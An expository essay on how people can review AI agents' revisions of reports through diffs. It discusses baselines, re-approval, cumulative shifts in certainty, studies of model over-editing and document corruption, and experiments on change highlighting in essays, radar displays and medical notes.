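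Ink & Switch, a research lab that builds experimental software, has prototyped several ways to display changes in prose. Its researchers found existing displays noisy and thought they gave a poor overview. In one prototype, a small symbol replaces each deletion, and the removed text appears when the reader points at it. Another shows replaced text in the margin. To summarize changes, they tried counts for each section, a horizontal bar that shows where in the document the changes fall, and circles that distinguish one big edit from many small ones. Counts of words or sentences suited prose better than counts of characters.

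The designers liked the hidden deletions and the horizontal bar best, but their preference isn't evidence that either display helps reviewers catch errors. Hiding deletions seems risky for an agent's drafts. If the agent drops a delayed order from the report, the manager sees only a small symbol unless they choose to point at it.

Ordinary text markup also does not show changes inside other changes well. Cohen and Chugh (2025), in *Ragged Blocks*, explain that underlines and background colours mark stretches of text within lines but show little of the text's structure. A moved paragraph with a new date in it needs one mark inside another. Cohen and Chugh developed a way to draw nested outlines around text without spreading it out much. They tested how compact the layout was, but did not test it with readers.

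### Why small edits make a diff more useful

An agent can revise a report by generating the whole text again or by submitting small edits, each of which identifies a passage and supplies its replacement. If it generates the whole text, it has to reproduce exactly every sentence that shouldn't change, and any it rewords will appear in the diff alongside the requested changes. Small edits leave the rest of the text unchanged, so the reviewer has fewer places to check.

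Models often change more than they need to, even in short pieces of code. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working functions, so they knew the smallest repair for each. One function needed a single changed line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Although its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair, a reviewer would have had 65 marked lines to read.

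Zhu and colleagues measured needless editing by subtracting the share of the code that the smallest repair changes from the share that a model changed. The average excess was 0.195, or roughly a fifth of the function. When they asked models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the excess fell by about a third, to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Newer models did not consistently edit less than the ones they replaced.

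The measure also matches reviewers' preferences. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs and chose the one in each pair that was easier to review. When a majority preferred one repair, it was the one with less excess editing 94.8% of the time. The functions averaged only about ten lines, so these results may not apply to changes that span many files.

Needless edits can also change what a program does. A language model labelled 34.7% of 530 heavily over-edited repairs as altering outputs or side effects. All of them passed the tests, which evidently did not cover the altered behaviour. A reviewer might have caught it, but would have had to find it among the other unnecessary changes.

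In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the share of each model's edits that were necessary. They asked every model for minimal changes and allowed one extra line per bug. On bugs that spanned several lines, the share was 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60.9% for GPT-5.5. But more of GPT-5.5's programs passed all the tests (84.3% against 75.8%), so a model that is better at fixing programs may also give reviewers more to read.

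Training may explain some of this excess editing. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for correct repairs and found that its edits grew larger as its repairs improved. Under that reward, a large rewrite that works earns as much as a one-word fix. When Zhu and colleagues also penalised unnecessary changes during training, a small model's excess editing on unfamiliar kinds of bugs was 0.050, compared with 0.189 when they rewarded correctness alone.

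Prose has no tests to run, and a needless edit can change its meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments. Even when asked for minimal or grammar-only edits, the models changed the essays' meaning more than the students had in their own revisions. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", and a grammar edit by Claude Haiku reversed the claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

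The experts' comments may have prompted some of these changes, since they covered arguments and evidence as well as grammar. But they can't explain all of them, because the emotional tone of the essays shifted even more when the models had no comments. The models were also small and inexpensive, so stronger models may change less. Still, a manager would want to find a change like the reversed sentence in a diff, and it would be much easier to find if the model hadn't changed the rest of the paragraph.

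None of these studies directly compares small edits with regenerated text. An agent that can edit files can still change more text than necessary, for example by submitting an "edit" that replaces a whole section. In tests by Chai and colleagues, only about half of Claude Code's edits were necessary, even though it could run the programs and see the errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that models introduce sparse but severe errors into documents they edit, and that giving them tools did not help.

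Small edits need checking too. *Reviser* (2026) presents a model that writes by moving a cursor and editing text, and warns that such a model can alter a text's meaning or attribution with small, targeted changes. A program that submits only small edits could still move the manager's contract from March to May, but the diff would show little else around that change.

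## Which earlier version to compare with, and what that hides

A diff can show the manager that the contract's end date moved from March to May only if the baseline still has March. Suppose the agent changed the date in the fifth report, and the manager approved that report after a glance. Comparing the sixth report with the fifth would not mark the date, since both have May, but comparing it with the fourth would.

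### Four possible baselines

| Baseline | Question for the reviewer | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The preceding draft | What did the agent just change? | The reviewer skipped a draft, or small changes have added up |
| The last version this reviewer read | What is new to me? | The software counts a version as read when the reviewer only opened it |
| The last approved version | What will my approval put into effect? | Nobody checked the earlier version properly before approving it |
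| The original | How far has the document moved from where it began? | So much has changed that the diff is as long as the document |

Comparing with the preceding draft suits someone who has just asked for a correction and wants to see whether the agent made it. Plannotator, a tool for reviewing agents' plans and code, compares plans this way by default, but reviewers can choose an older version from a list, according to its guide to plan versions (backnotprop, 2026). The tool treats plans as versions of one another if they share a first heading, a date and a project, so it can pair two unrelated plans from the same day. It would not pair the manager's weekly reports, because their dates differ.

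Some tools make it hard to see only the changes from the agent's last turn. In *Easy way to see "diff" of the last turn in Antigravity 2.0*, a user of Google's coding tool complains that its review view shows every difference from the entire chat instead of only those from the last turn, which the Antigravity editor can show. According to OpenAI's *Review*, the Codex app shows uncommitted changes by default, meaning those not yet saved to the project's history, and people can switch to the last turn or to everything on the current branch. The app also shows the user's own edits, so a reviewer can't assume that every mark is the agent's work.

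A reviewer who has skipped a draft needs to compare the new one with the last version they reviewed. Plannotator gives the example of someone who reviews a 40-file pull request on Tuesday and returns on Thursday to find nine new commits (saved sets of changes). The full diff covers all 40 files again, and the diff for the latest commit leaves out the other eight commits. A comparison between Tuesday's version and Thursday's covers only the files that changed in between, perhaps six.

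That comparison shows only the net result, so it omits any line that one commit added and a later one removed. This usually saves effort, but it is a drawback if someone used the draft in between. For example, if the fifth report went to the directors with a wrong sales figure and the sixth restores the right one, a diff between the fourth and sixth does not show that the directors have the wrong number.

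Two people reviewing the same document may have read different versions, so the software needs a separate baseline for each. It also has to keep the old text. Plannotator points out that a record of which version someone read is useless if that version no longer exists, which can happen when programmers rewrite a project's history.

GitHub (2025) announced a menu for choosing which commits to review, including those made since the last review. Plannotator still said in July 2026 that GitHub's website did not make this comparison automatically, though it has an interest in pointing out the gap. Graphite, another code review tool, compares the first submitted version with the latest by default. Reviewers who return to an updated pull request can click a button to compare it with the last version they reviewed.

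None of this software can detect whether somebody read a version. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* explains that reviewers can tick a file as viewed, and that the tick disappears if the file later changes. But ticking a file hides it whether the reviewer read it carefully or only glanced at it.

The last approved version is usually the most informative baseline for the approval decision, because comparing the draft with it shows what approval would change. Code review tools often use something close to it. Gerrit's *Patch Sets* describes a tool that compares the latest version of a proposed change with the file currently in the project, unless the reviewer picks an earlier version of the proposal. For the manager, the baseline would be the report that last went to the directors. If the manager approved that report without reading it, the diff won't mark any errors carried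 over into the new draft.

The original is a good baseline for a document that several people revise over weeks, such as a contract, where small concessions can add up. It is a poor baseline for the weekly report because, after six months, nearly every figure and most of the sentences will differ from the first report, and the diff could be longer than the report itself.

Any of these baselines can mislead reviewers if somebody else has changed the document since. Programmers often rebase a proposed change, which means moving it onto a newer version of the program. A diff between the versions before and after the move includes other people's work. Kober-Sotzek describes an addition to the code review tool Gerrit that labels blocks of changed lines if they clearly come from a rebase and leaves the doubtful ones unlabelled. A report has the same problem when a colleague edits it between two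 of the agent's drafts.

A sensible default is to compare the draft with the last version the manager read and keep the last approved version one click away. Plannotator recommends showing which baseline was chosen and letting the reviewer change it, because a tool can choose wrongly. A reviewer who doesn't know the baseline also can't tell which version an unmarked sentence matches.

### When an approval no longer matches the draft

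An approval applies only to the version the reviewer saw. If the agent edits the document afterwards, the new text could go into use without review. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that faulty code can reach a program this way, and that an attacker could add dangerous code just before the proposed change is merged into the main program.

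As an optional safeguard, GitHub records the diff at the moment of approval and cancels the approval if the diff later changes, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. Nobody can then merge the code until someone approves it again. GitHub (2023) extended this to changes in the merge base, the most recent version that the proposal and the main program share. When the merge base changes, the proposed lines may be the same ones the reviewer approved, but the code around them has changed.

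The same rule would help the manager. If the agent corrects a figure between approval and sending, the software should hold the report until the manager approves the correction. With the approved version as the baseline, the diff would show only that figure, and the manager could check it in seconds.

If every change cancels earlier approvals, a reviewer who approves a draft but suggests a better word has to approve it again once the agent changes that word. People become habituated to frequent, trivial requests. GitHub offers a milder rule for pull requests with many reviewers: old approvals stand, but someone other than the person who made the latest change must approve that change. Its documentation calls cancelling approvals the safer choice if unapproved content might slip into an approved proposal. An agent that keeps editing after approval can cause this by accident, so cancelling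 seems the better default for agents' drafts.

### Small changes that add up

Cumulative change is the total difference that builds up over several versions, each of which changed little. For example, the agent might write three drafts about a new delivery route, each slightly different from the one before.

| Draft | Sentence | Difference from the preceding draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The new route may reduce costs. | |
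| 2 | The new route reduces costs in most cases. | "may reduce" becomes "reduces"; "in most cases" added |
| 3 | The new route reduces costs. | "in most cases" removed |

In the second draft, the agent changes "may reduce" to "reduces" and adds a three-word qualification that seems to replace "may". In the third, it cuts those three words, which a busy reader might take for padding. A manager who compares the third draft with the second sees only that cut. Comparing the third with the first shows that "may reduce" has become "reduces", so a possibility is now stated as fact, though nobody has established it.

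A diff against the last version the manager read shows the whole shift if that version was the first draft. But if the manager looked at the diff every week, each draft became the next baseline, so they saw the shift in the same two small steps. To see the whole shift, they then need a baseline that changes less often, such as the last version they read in full. Software should therefore record full readings separately from glances at a diff.

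Language models shift the certainty of text in this way. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then paraphrase their own output for up to five rounds. They compared every round with the original sentence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the radiology sentences expressed more certainty than the original after one round, and 40% did after five. For most models, the share that expressed less certainty stayed low and roughly flat. In the scientific sentences, most of the shift came in the first round, so a diff of the first revision would have included most of it.

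A language model judged which version of each sentence was more certain. Its judgments matched the average of human raters better than a typical rater's did, but the raters agreed with one another only weakly. So even when managers compare a draft with the right earlier version, they may disagree about whether an edit changed the meaning or only the style.

These models were told to rewrite every sentence, which an agent updating a report shouldn't do. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than Haiku, was not much safer under those instructions. It altered the certainty of 27% of the radiology sentences in a single paraphrase, compared with 29% for Haiku. Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 51% to 40%. The instruction about certainty mostly balanced increases in certainty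 with decreases, so many individual sentences still changed.

Requests to improve the style may be riskier still. In *Paper Pilot* (2026), two models received carefully hedged paragraphs and the underlying data, with instructions to make the text "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". They strengthened claims or removed hedges in all 45 cases. Rules that tied the edits to the evidence cut this rate to 60–63%.

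Revision can also make drafts more cautious. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), an agent revised its writing in response to criticism. In all three runs that reached a third draft, hedges were more frequent in that draft than in the first, and in one run they rose from 2.4 to 9.4 per thousand words. Three runs are too few to establish a tendency, but a reviewer who watches only for overconfidence could miss a clear warning becoming vague.

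An automatic limit on each edit does not necessarily limit the total change. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to make arguments more appropriate for discussion, rewarding edits that stayed close in meaning to the sentence being changed. But when the model revises an argument several times, each round starts from the previous round's output, so a series of edits that each meet this requirement can still end up far from the original.

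### How much repeated AI edits damage a document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* measures how much content survives a long series of edits. Researchers at Microsoft gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked them to make a change and then reverse it. In one task, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could count any difference in content as damage.

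After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, three of the strongest models at the time had damaged 25% of the content on average. Longer documents were damaged more, with GPT-5.4 preserving 91% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) but 60% in documents ten times as long. The manager's report would be roughly 2,700 tokens, between the sizes at which the model preserved 90% and 79%. Strong models did much less damage to Python code, with average losses below 1%, according to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*.

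About 80% of the damage came from a few rounds that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points, rather than from small errors adding up. In other rounds, the models reproduced the document almost perfectly. A reviewer who looked at every diff would have a fair chance of noticing a loss that large. But if they skipped that draft, the next diff would start from the damaged version and would not show the loss, unless the baseline was the last version they had read.

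The stronger models mostly corrupted content in place, while the weaker ones tended to delete it, so a reviewer can't rely on a drop in length to spot the damage. Many tasks also involved reorganising the whole document, so a reviewer reading a line-by-line diff could easily miss an altered entry among the moved ones.

Microsoft calls the benchmark a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says its simple agent setup does not represent finished products. The models have also improved quickly. After 20 edits, GPT-4o preserved 15% of the content and GPT-5.4 preserved 71%. The tested versions were released 16 months apart. Companies have released stronger models since then, so 25% is probably too high an estimate of the damage a current agent would do.

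Settings that reduce one kind of distortion can increase another. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that information became distorted as models repeatedly regenerated text, mainly by translating it, and that restrictive prompts and less random output reduced the distortion. But in the tests by Belem and colleagues, removing the randomness made changes in certainty more common.

### Errors in text that stays the same

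Comparing with an older version doesn't reveal an error that was in the first version, because every later version contains the same words and no diff marks them. Someone who reread the whole report each week would at least have another chance to notice the error.

Assume that one full reading catches a particular error with probability 0.4 and so misses it with probability 0.6. If the manager reads the whole report five times, and the readings are independent, the error survives all five with probability

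0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

If the manager reads the full report once and then looks only at diffs, the error has a 60% chance of surviving. On these assumptions, using diffs makes it almost eight times as likely to survive.

But the manager's attention fell quickly after the first few weeks. If each of the four later readings has only a 5% chance of catching the error, it survives all five with probability

0.6 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.49

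Replacing those four readings with diffs now raises the chance of survival by 11 percentage points, compared with 52 before. The increase is smaller because the readings being replaced were so cursory.

Assuming that readings are independent is also optimistic, because the same person often misses the same error for the same reason. A manager who doesn't know when the contract ends will overlook a wrong date however often they read it. In the extreme case, the manager recognises 40% of errors on the first reading and never recognises the rest, so five careful readings leave 60% of the errors in place, the same as one reading.

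### Old errors in medical records

Doctors commonly start a note by copying the patient's previous one. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol, 2019) describes the resulting notes as bloated and often containing redundant information and errors.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured duplication in 104 million notes from one US health system. A word counted as a duplicate if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By that measure, 50.1% of the words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. A doctor seeing ten patients with records of median length would have about 85 pages to review in a day, and half of that text would be duplicated.

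Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copied errors can spread through a record until there are too many copies to correct. They measured how much text people carry forward but did not count the errors in it. Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, and all of them said copying can add errors to notes. Clinicians admitted forgetting to update copied text, especially in hectic surroundings. They also valued copy tools, partly because copying a radiology report avoids the mistakes people make when they restate it.

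Unlike someone reading a diff, a doctor sees the old text again in every note, often with no sign that it is old. Researchers have tried highlighting the new text, which would make the note quicker to read but leave the copied half unchecked. Steinkamp and colleagues propose replacing separate notes with one shared document that has a version history. An error would then exist in one place and need only one correction, though somebody would still have to notice it. They advise against simply banning copying, because doctors would then have to piece a patient's history together from many short notes. A manager who saw only diffs would similarly have to piece a document together from separate changes.

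### Changes the agent should have made

A diff cannot mark a change that the agent failed to make. Suppose a late order arrives on Thursday. The agent updates the table of orders but leaves the sentence "Four orders are late" in the summary. The diff marks the table but not the sentence, which is now wrong. If the agent overlooks the delivery altogether, the diff may be empty, as it would be after a week in which nothing happened.

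A reviewer can notice an omission only if they know what should have changed. Students in Skitka's experiment had gauges that showed the events their aid failed to announce, and they still missed many of those events. A manager who sees only a diff has nothing comparable to show which changes are missing.

If the manager asked for specific corrections, they can check the diff against their own list. backnotprop recommends this for revised plans, along with a check for new problems. For routine updates, a separate program could build the list from the data, with items such as "one order arrived" and "two suppliers changed their prices". Any item without a matching change in the report is a possible omission. The agent shouldn't write this list from memory, because if it overlooked the order in the report, it would probably leave it off the list too.

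### Checks that go beyond the diff

Periodic full readings give reviewers another chance to catch old errors. With the assumed numbers, one more reading as careful as the first lowers an error's chance of surviving from 0.6 to 0.36, while four inattentive readings lower it only to 0.49.

Infrequent careful readings can also work better than frequent careless ones. If the manager reads the report carefully every four weeks, catching an error 40% of the time, an error in the first report lasts an average of 0.6 × 4 ÷ 0.4 = 6 weeks after the first reading. If they reread it every week but catch the error only 5% of the time after the first reading, it lasts an average of 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12 weeks. This comparison depends on the four-weekly readings staying careful, which scheduling them can't guarantee. A colleague who has never seen the report might be a better reader, since they may recognise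 different errors.

The software could also call for a full reading once the changes since the last full reading add up to a threshold, such as a fifth of the words. Some programmers already judge for themselves when this is needed. In *Github Pull Request Review*, Hugo shares a line of code that resets the "viewed" ticks on a pull request, for use when many small changes have added up. A threshold alone would not be enough, because a report that barely changes would never reach it, and its old errors would remain.

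Showing the passages that depend on an edit would help reviewers catch some missing changes. When the agent edits the table of late orders, the software could display the unchanged summary sentence about late orders beside it. Programs can find many such links in code, because a function's name appears wherever other code uses it. In a report, software could search for repeated names, dates and figures. It would find a second mention of the Hale contract in a timetable but might miss a reference to it as "our main supplier's agreement". If it also included looser matches, the manager would soon have most of the report to read again.

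Text can also become wrong when the facts behind it change. GitHub's merge base rule addresses a similar problem in code by cancelling an approval when the underlying program changes, even if the change is unrelated to the proposal. A report could use a more selective rule if the software stored the source record for each factual sentence and the value at the last check. If Hale and the company agreed on a new end date, the stored value would no longer match the contract record, and the software would mark the sentence even if the agent had not changed it.

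The agent would most likely create those links, and if it linked a sentence to the wrong record, the sentence could go out of date without being marked. Links also don't help when the source was wrong from the beginning, or when the sentence is a judgment such as "Hale is a reliable supplier", which has no single record behind it. The manager would have to catch those problems by reading the full draft.

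## Experiments on whether marking changes helps people notice them

If the manager's diff uses the right baseline, it shows that the contract now ends in May instead of March, but the manager still has to notice the change. Few experiments have tested whether marking changes helps people notice them, and none of the ones described here used AI-written drafts. One compared ways of marking changes in essays, several used radar screens, and a small trial used patients' medical notes.

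### Marking changes in essays

In *New Techniques for Merging Text Versions*, Dadgari and Stuerzlinger asked 20 people to merge pairs of similar essays, each about 1,000 words long. The cover story was that a student had lost an essay, rewritten it and then found the original. Participants had to compare the two versions paragraph by paragraph, without a spellchecker, and copy the longer paragraph of each pair into a new document if it had no spelling errors. They also had to copy any paragraph that appeared in only one version. Missing a paragraph or copying one with a spelling error counted as a mistake.

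Each participant used five displays, with both one and two document windows, in an order that varied. One display had no marks. Two imitated Microsoft Word, one using its balloons and the other its strikeout and underlining. Dadgari and Stuerzlinger designed the other two. Their highlighting display put new text on a yellow background and blacked out deleted text until the reader pointed at it. Their overlay display laid one version on top of the other and coloured the text that appeared in only one.

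| Display | Mean errors, one window | Mean errors, two windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No marks | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Balloons | 2.7 | 2.05 |
| Strikeout and underline | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Highlighting | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Overlay | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The results for two windows are the fairer test of marks because participants always had both essays on screen, whereas with one window and no marks they had to look back and forth between the screen and the older essay on paper. With two windows, highlighting reduced errors by 40%, from 2.5 to 1.5, while balloons reduced them by 18%. Dadgari and Stuerzlinger think balloons did worse because they put deleted text too far from where it used to be. Participants also finished faster with highlighting, overlay or strikeout than with no marks.

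The printed statistics are inconsistent. Dadgari and Stuerzlinger tested the differences with the F statistic, which divides the variation between displays by the variation that chance would produce. If the displays made no difference, F would be around 1. For errors in one window, they report F = 0.63 and p < 0.01, but an F of 0.63 gives a p of about 0.64, and p < 0.01 requires an F of about 3.4. For errors in two windows, they report F = 1.19 and p < 0.05, which requires an F of about 2.4. In one window, they also report that strikeout differed significantly from overlay but not from highlighting, although overlay and highlighting had the same mean.

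The means may be correct, and one fewer error per essay would be worthwhile. But the paper doesn't reliably show how easily chance could have produced that difference.

The task was also much simpler than approving a report. Participants chose between paragraphs by length and spelling, so they never had to judge whether an edit was right. "March" and "May" are both spelled correctly, and participants following the length rule would have chosen "March" only because it has two more letters.

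Like the manager in week six, however, most participants must have skimmed, although Dadgari and Stuerzlinger thought the spelling rule would force them to read everything. They took 20 to 30 minutes over the tasks, or two to three minutes for each of the ten pairs of essays, and reading even one 1,000-word essay takes four minutes at 250 words a minute. The marks may therefore have helped people who were not reading closely, which is what a diff has to do for a tired reviewer.

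Several participants preferred highlighting to strikeout because it hid deleted text they didn't need, and some said that reading struck-out text strained their eyes. Unlike the manager, they never had to ask why a sentence was missing. Ratings also didn't reliably reflect performance. In two windows, participants gave overlay and balloons the same median rating, 4 out of 7, although they made fewer errors with overlay.

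Software can also animate the change from one version to the next. Chevalier, Dragicevic and colleagues (2010) found in *Using Text Animated Transitions to Support Navigation in Document Histories* that people followed changes between revisions better with smooth animation than by flipping between pages. Animation restores some of the motion that normally draws the eye to a change. The pages people flipped between were unmarked, so this comparison can't show whether animation is better than a diff.

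### A log of changes for radar operators

Naval radar operators watch a map of moving aircraft and must notice when one turns towards their ship, speeds up or suddenly descends. Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John, researchers at the company Pacific Science & Engineering, designed CHEX (Change History EXplicit), a log of such changes.

Whenever an aircraft changes its behaviour, CHEX adds a row to a table beside the map, with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description of the change. The map stays uncluttered until the operator selects a row. The program then circles that aircraft on the map and highlights its other rows in the table. Selecting an aircraft on the map also highlights its rows. The operator can sort the table, for example by aircraft.

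In the first experiment, published in 2003, students had to identify the most threatening changes, both while watching the map and after a minute of mental arithmetic. Smallman and St. John report in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* that students who had only the map identified 34% of critical changes. The students had expected to do better, and their confidence ratings fell by 26% after they tried the task.

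A plain list of changes beside the map improved performance. Adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not improve it further. Smallman and St. John had predicted that the circles would clutter the map and convey little, since they all look alike. On a crowded map of 40 aircraft, students using CHEX identified changes 80% faster than with the map alone and 40% faster than with the circles. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports a smaller advantage over the circles, which took 29% more time than CHEX. That figure may also include the less crowded maps.

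St. John, Smallman and Manes followed this in 2005 with an experiment on 35 people, about seven for each of five displays, reported in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*. Participants watched roughly 50 aircraft and were to report every significant change by selecting the aircraft and then what had changed. Five times in each 15-minute session, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

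One group had only the map. Two groups could replay the interruption at 20 times normal speed, and in one group's replay, red triangles marked the aircraft that had changed. A fourth group had triangles that stayed on the map until the participant reported the change, and the fifth had CHEX.

| Display | Changes reported | Average time to report a change seen live | Average time after an interruption |
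| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map only | 60% | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Unmarked replay | 60% | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| CHEX | 100% | 1 second | 10 seconds |

With the map alone, people missed up to 48% of the changes that happened during interruptions, and they missed 30% even of those that happened while they were watching.

The unmarked replay was worse than no aid, because it took time to watch and people still had to spot the changes themselves. Marking the changes in the replay raised the share that people reported to nearly 80%. Participants with the unmarked replay still used it more than 30 times per session, and their use did not decline during the experiment, so reviewers liking a display is poor evidence that it works.

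People whose triangles stayed on the map missed few changes, but they made more mistakes about what had changed than any other group. The triangles showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so participants often guessed. Likewise, a label such as "this section has changed" would direct the manager to the right paragraph but wouldn't show that the date used to be March. A diff with the old and new wording shows both where the text changed and how.

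The perfect score with CHEX is less impressive than it looks, because the software listed only the changes that counted as significant and participants could copy their answers from the table. A diff of the manager's report lists every change in wording, and no program can reliably pick out the ones that matter. CHEX's designers also ran these tests, and their participants had no other work to do while watching the map.

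### When people have other tasks

*Supporting dynamic change detection* describes an experiment in which 51 students had several jobs at once, as an operator on a real ship does. They classified aircraft by threat level, estimated how soon hostile ones would reach the ship, and fired missiles at them. They also had to notice when an aircraft that had seemed harmless or uncertain became hostile. CHEX was available to 25 of the students.

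Each four-minute scenario contained 33 changes, eight of them critical. The log listed all 33 without distinguishing between them, so about three quarters of its entries were not critical. It therefore resembled a diff more closely than the log in the 2005 experiment did.

The students with CHEX missed 14.9% of critical changes, and those without it missed 13.2%. Chance could easily explain the difference, so the log did not clearly reduce detection overall, but it also did not produce the large gains seen in the earlier experiments. The students with CHEX also let more hostile aircraft hit the ship and rated their mental load higher (7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.3). They did not report significantly more time pressure.

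Eye tracking showed that students with CHEX missed significantly more of the changes they looked at than students without it, but did no better or worse on changes they never looked at. The researchers counted a change as looked at if the student's gaze rested on or near the aircraft, or its row in the log, for at least a tenth of a second in the 15 seconds after the change. Students in both groups looked at nearly nine in ten critical changes.

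Students with CHEX spent longer looking at the changes they missed than the other students did, so hurried reading doesn't explain these misses. The researchers suggest that the log took up attention the students needed to understand what they were seeing. Yet students looked at the log only 2.4% of the time. Occasional glances at its crowded table may have disrupted their work, or they may have spent effort repeatedly deciding whether to check it.

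The method of counting could explain some of the effect, since only students with CHEX could "look at" a change by glancing at a row in a table. But this is unlikely to be the main reason, because both groups looked at almost the same share of changes (88.3% with CHEX and 89.1% without).

In a second experiment, 39 other students used the same simulation without the extra jobs. They only had to press a button when an aircraft became hostile, and the program displayed the threat level of any aircraft they selected. CHEX now helped considerably.

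| | Several tasks (51 students) | Detecting changes only (39 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of CHEX on missed changes | No significant difference overall | Far fewer misses |
| Mental load with CHEX, out of 10 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Mental load without CHEX | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Time spent looking at the log | 2.4% | 11.5% |

The two groups in the second experiment differed by 1.6 standard deviations in the share of changes they missed, a large effect. CHEX also made students faster and reduced both kinds of miss, especially changes they never looked at. In the seconds after a change, students using CHEX looked at the log far more than at the radar. Relying on the log worked because it contained every change, whereas a diff leaves out unchanged sentences that have become false.

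The two experiments differed in how they measured detection as well as in the number of tasks. In the first, students never reported changes directly, so the researchers counted a change as detected if the student acted on that aircraft within 15 seconds. A student who clicked on it for another reason still got credit for noticing the change. The researchers think this is why students without CHEX appeared to miss far fewer changes in the first experiment than in the second, even though they had more to do. The miss rates of 13.2% and 14.9% in the first experiment are therefore probably too low. Competing tasks are still the most likely reason CHEX stopped helping, because the log was the same in both experiments.

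### Highlighting new information in medical notes

Doctors' notes are closer to the manager's report, because each often repeats much of the one before. In *Impact of a Prototype Visualization Tool for New Information*, Farri, Rahman and colleagues (2012) tested a display that highlights what is new in each note, with different colours for symptoms, test results, treatment plans and other kinds of information. Eight interns, doctors at the start of their training, each handled two simulated cases, one with highlighting and one without. For each case, they read eight or nine real notes from the past year and wrote a new document while thinking aloud.

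The interns averaged about 18 minutes with highlighting and 22 without it. (The paper reports averages of 36 and 43 minutes, which are totals for two interns.) If highlighting made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. Five of the eight interns were faster with highlighting and three were slower.

| Task | Average minutes without highlighting | Average minutes with highlighting |
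| --- | --- | --- |
| Admit a patient with a skin infection | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| Summarise a patient's record | 22.5 | 13 |
| Write a referral | 21.5 | 14.5 |
| Admit a patient with pneumonia | 22 | 21 |

Farri and colleagues suggest that highlighting saves time on summaries and referrals but not on admissions, where the doctor may need the patient's whole history. That is plausible, but each average covers only two people. One intern finished both cases in under ten minutes, using highlighting for the referral but not for the first admission, a skin infection. Without that intern, highlighting no longer saves time on the referral but does save time on that admission.

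The accuracy results were more encouraging. Without highlighting, interns said 27 times that they could not find information that was in the notes, compared with 9 times with highlighting. They drew 9 wrong conclusions without highlighting and 5 with it (the paper's abstract mistakenly calls these "accurate inferences"). Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.08 and p = 0.09). The number of correct conclusions hardly changed, at 113 without highlighting and 107 with it.

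The count of missing information includes only cases where an intern looked for something and mentioned that they couldn't find it. It leaves out any cases where an intern relied on the highlighting and never thought to search the rest of the note, which are the most worrying. One intern recognised this danger, saying "It could mislead you because it's saying that's the only change". Another objected to highlighting vital signs, such as blood pressure, because they always change. Five comments on how the display affected attention were positive and four were negative.

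Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues (2017), three of whom had worked on this trial, later overstated its findings. In *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings*, they write that highlighting saved time, although the trial could not establish that.

Zhang and colleagues also tested software designed to select only the new information that matters to a doctor. They compared its choices with those of four medical students, who agreed only 68% of the time before a doctor resolved their disagreements. The software found 87% of the relevant new sentences, and 62% of the sentences it selected were relevant. A reviewer who read only the highlighted sentences would miss about one relevant new sentence in eight. A plain diff would mark every change in wording, but the reviewer would have to filter out the trivial ones.

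The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funded a follow-up project from 2013 to 2018. According to AHRQ's *Discovery and Visualization of New Information from Clinical Reports*, the team built a highlighting tool and tried it with clinicians in a test version of a medical records system. The summary doesn't include times or error rates with and without highlighting, so the trial with eight interns is still the best available comparison.

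### Approving drafts between other duties

A manager can usually leave a draft until after a meeting, while a radar operator can't pause the aircraft. Spending two minutes on the diff and nothing else resembles the experiment in which CHEX helped, whereas checking it during a phone call is more like the one in which CHEX failed. A programmer supervising several agents that keep producing changes has even more in common with the busy radar operator. For both the manager and the programmer, setting aside a short period for review may matter as much as the design of the diff.

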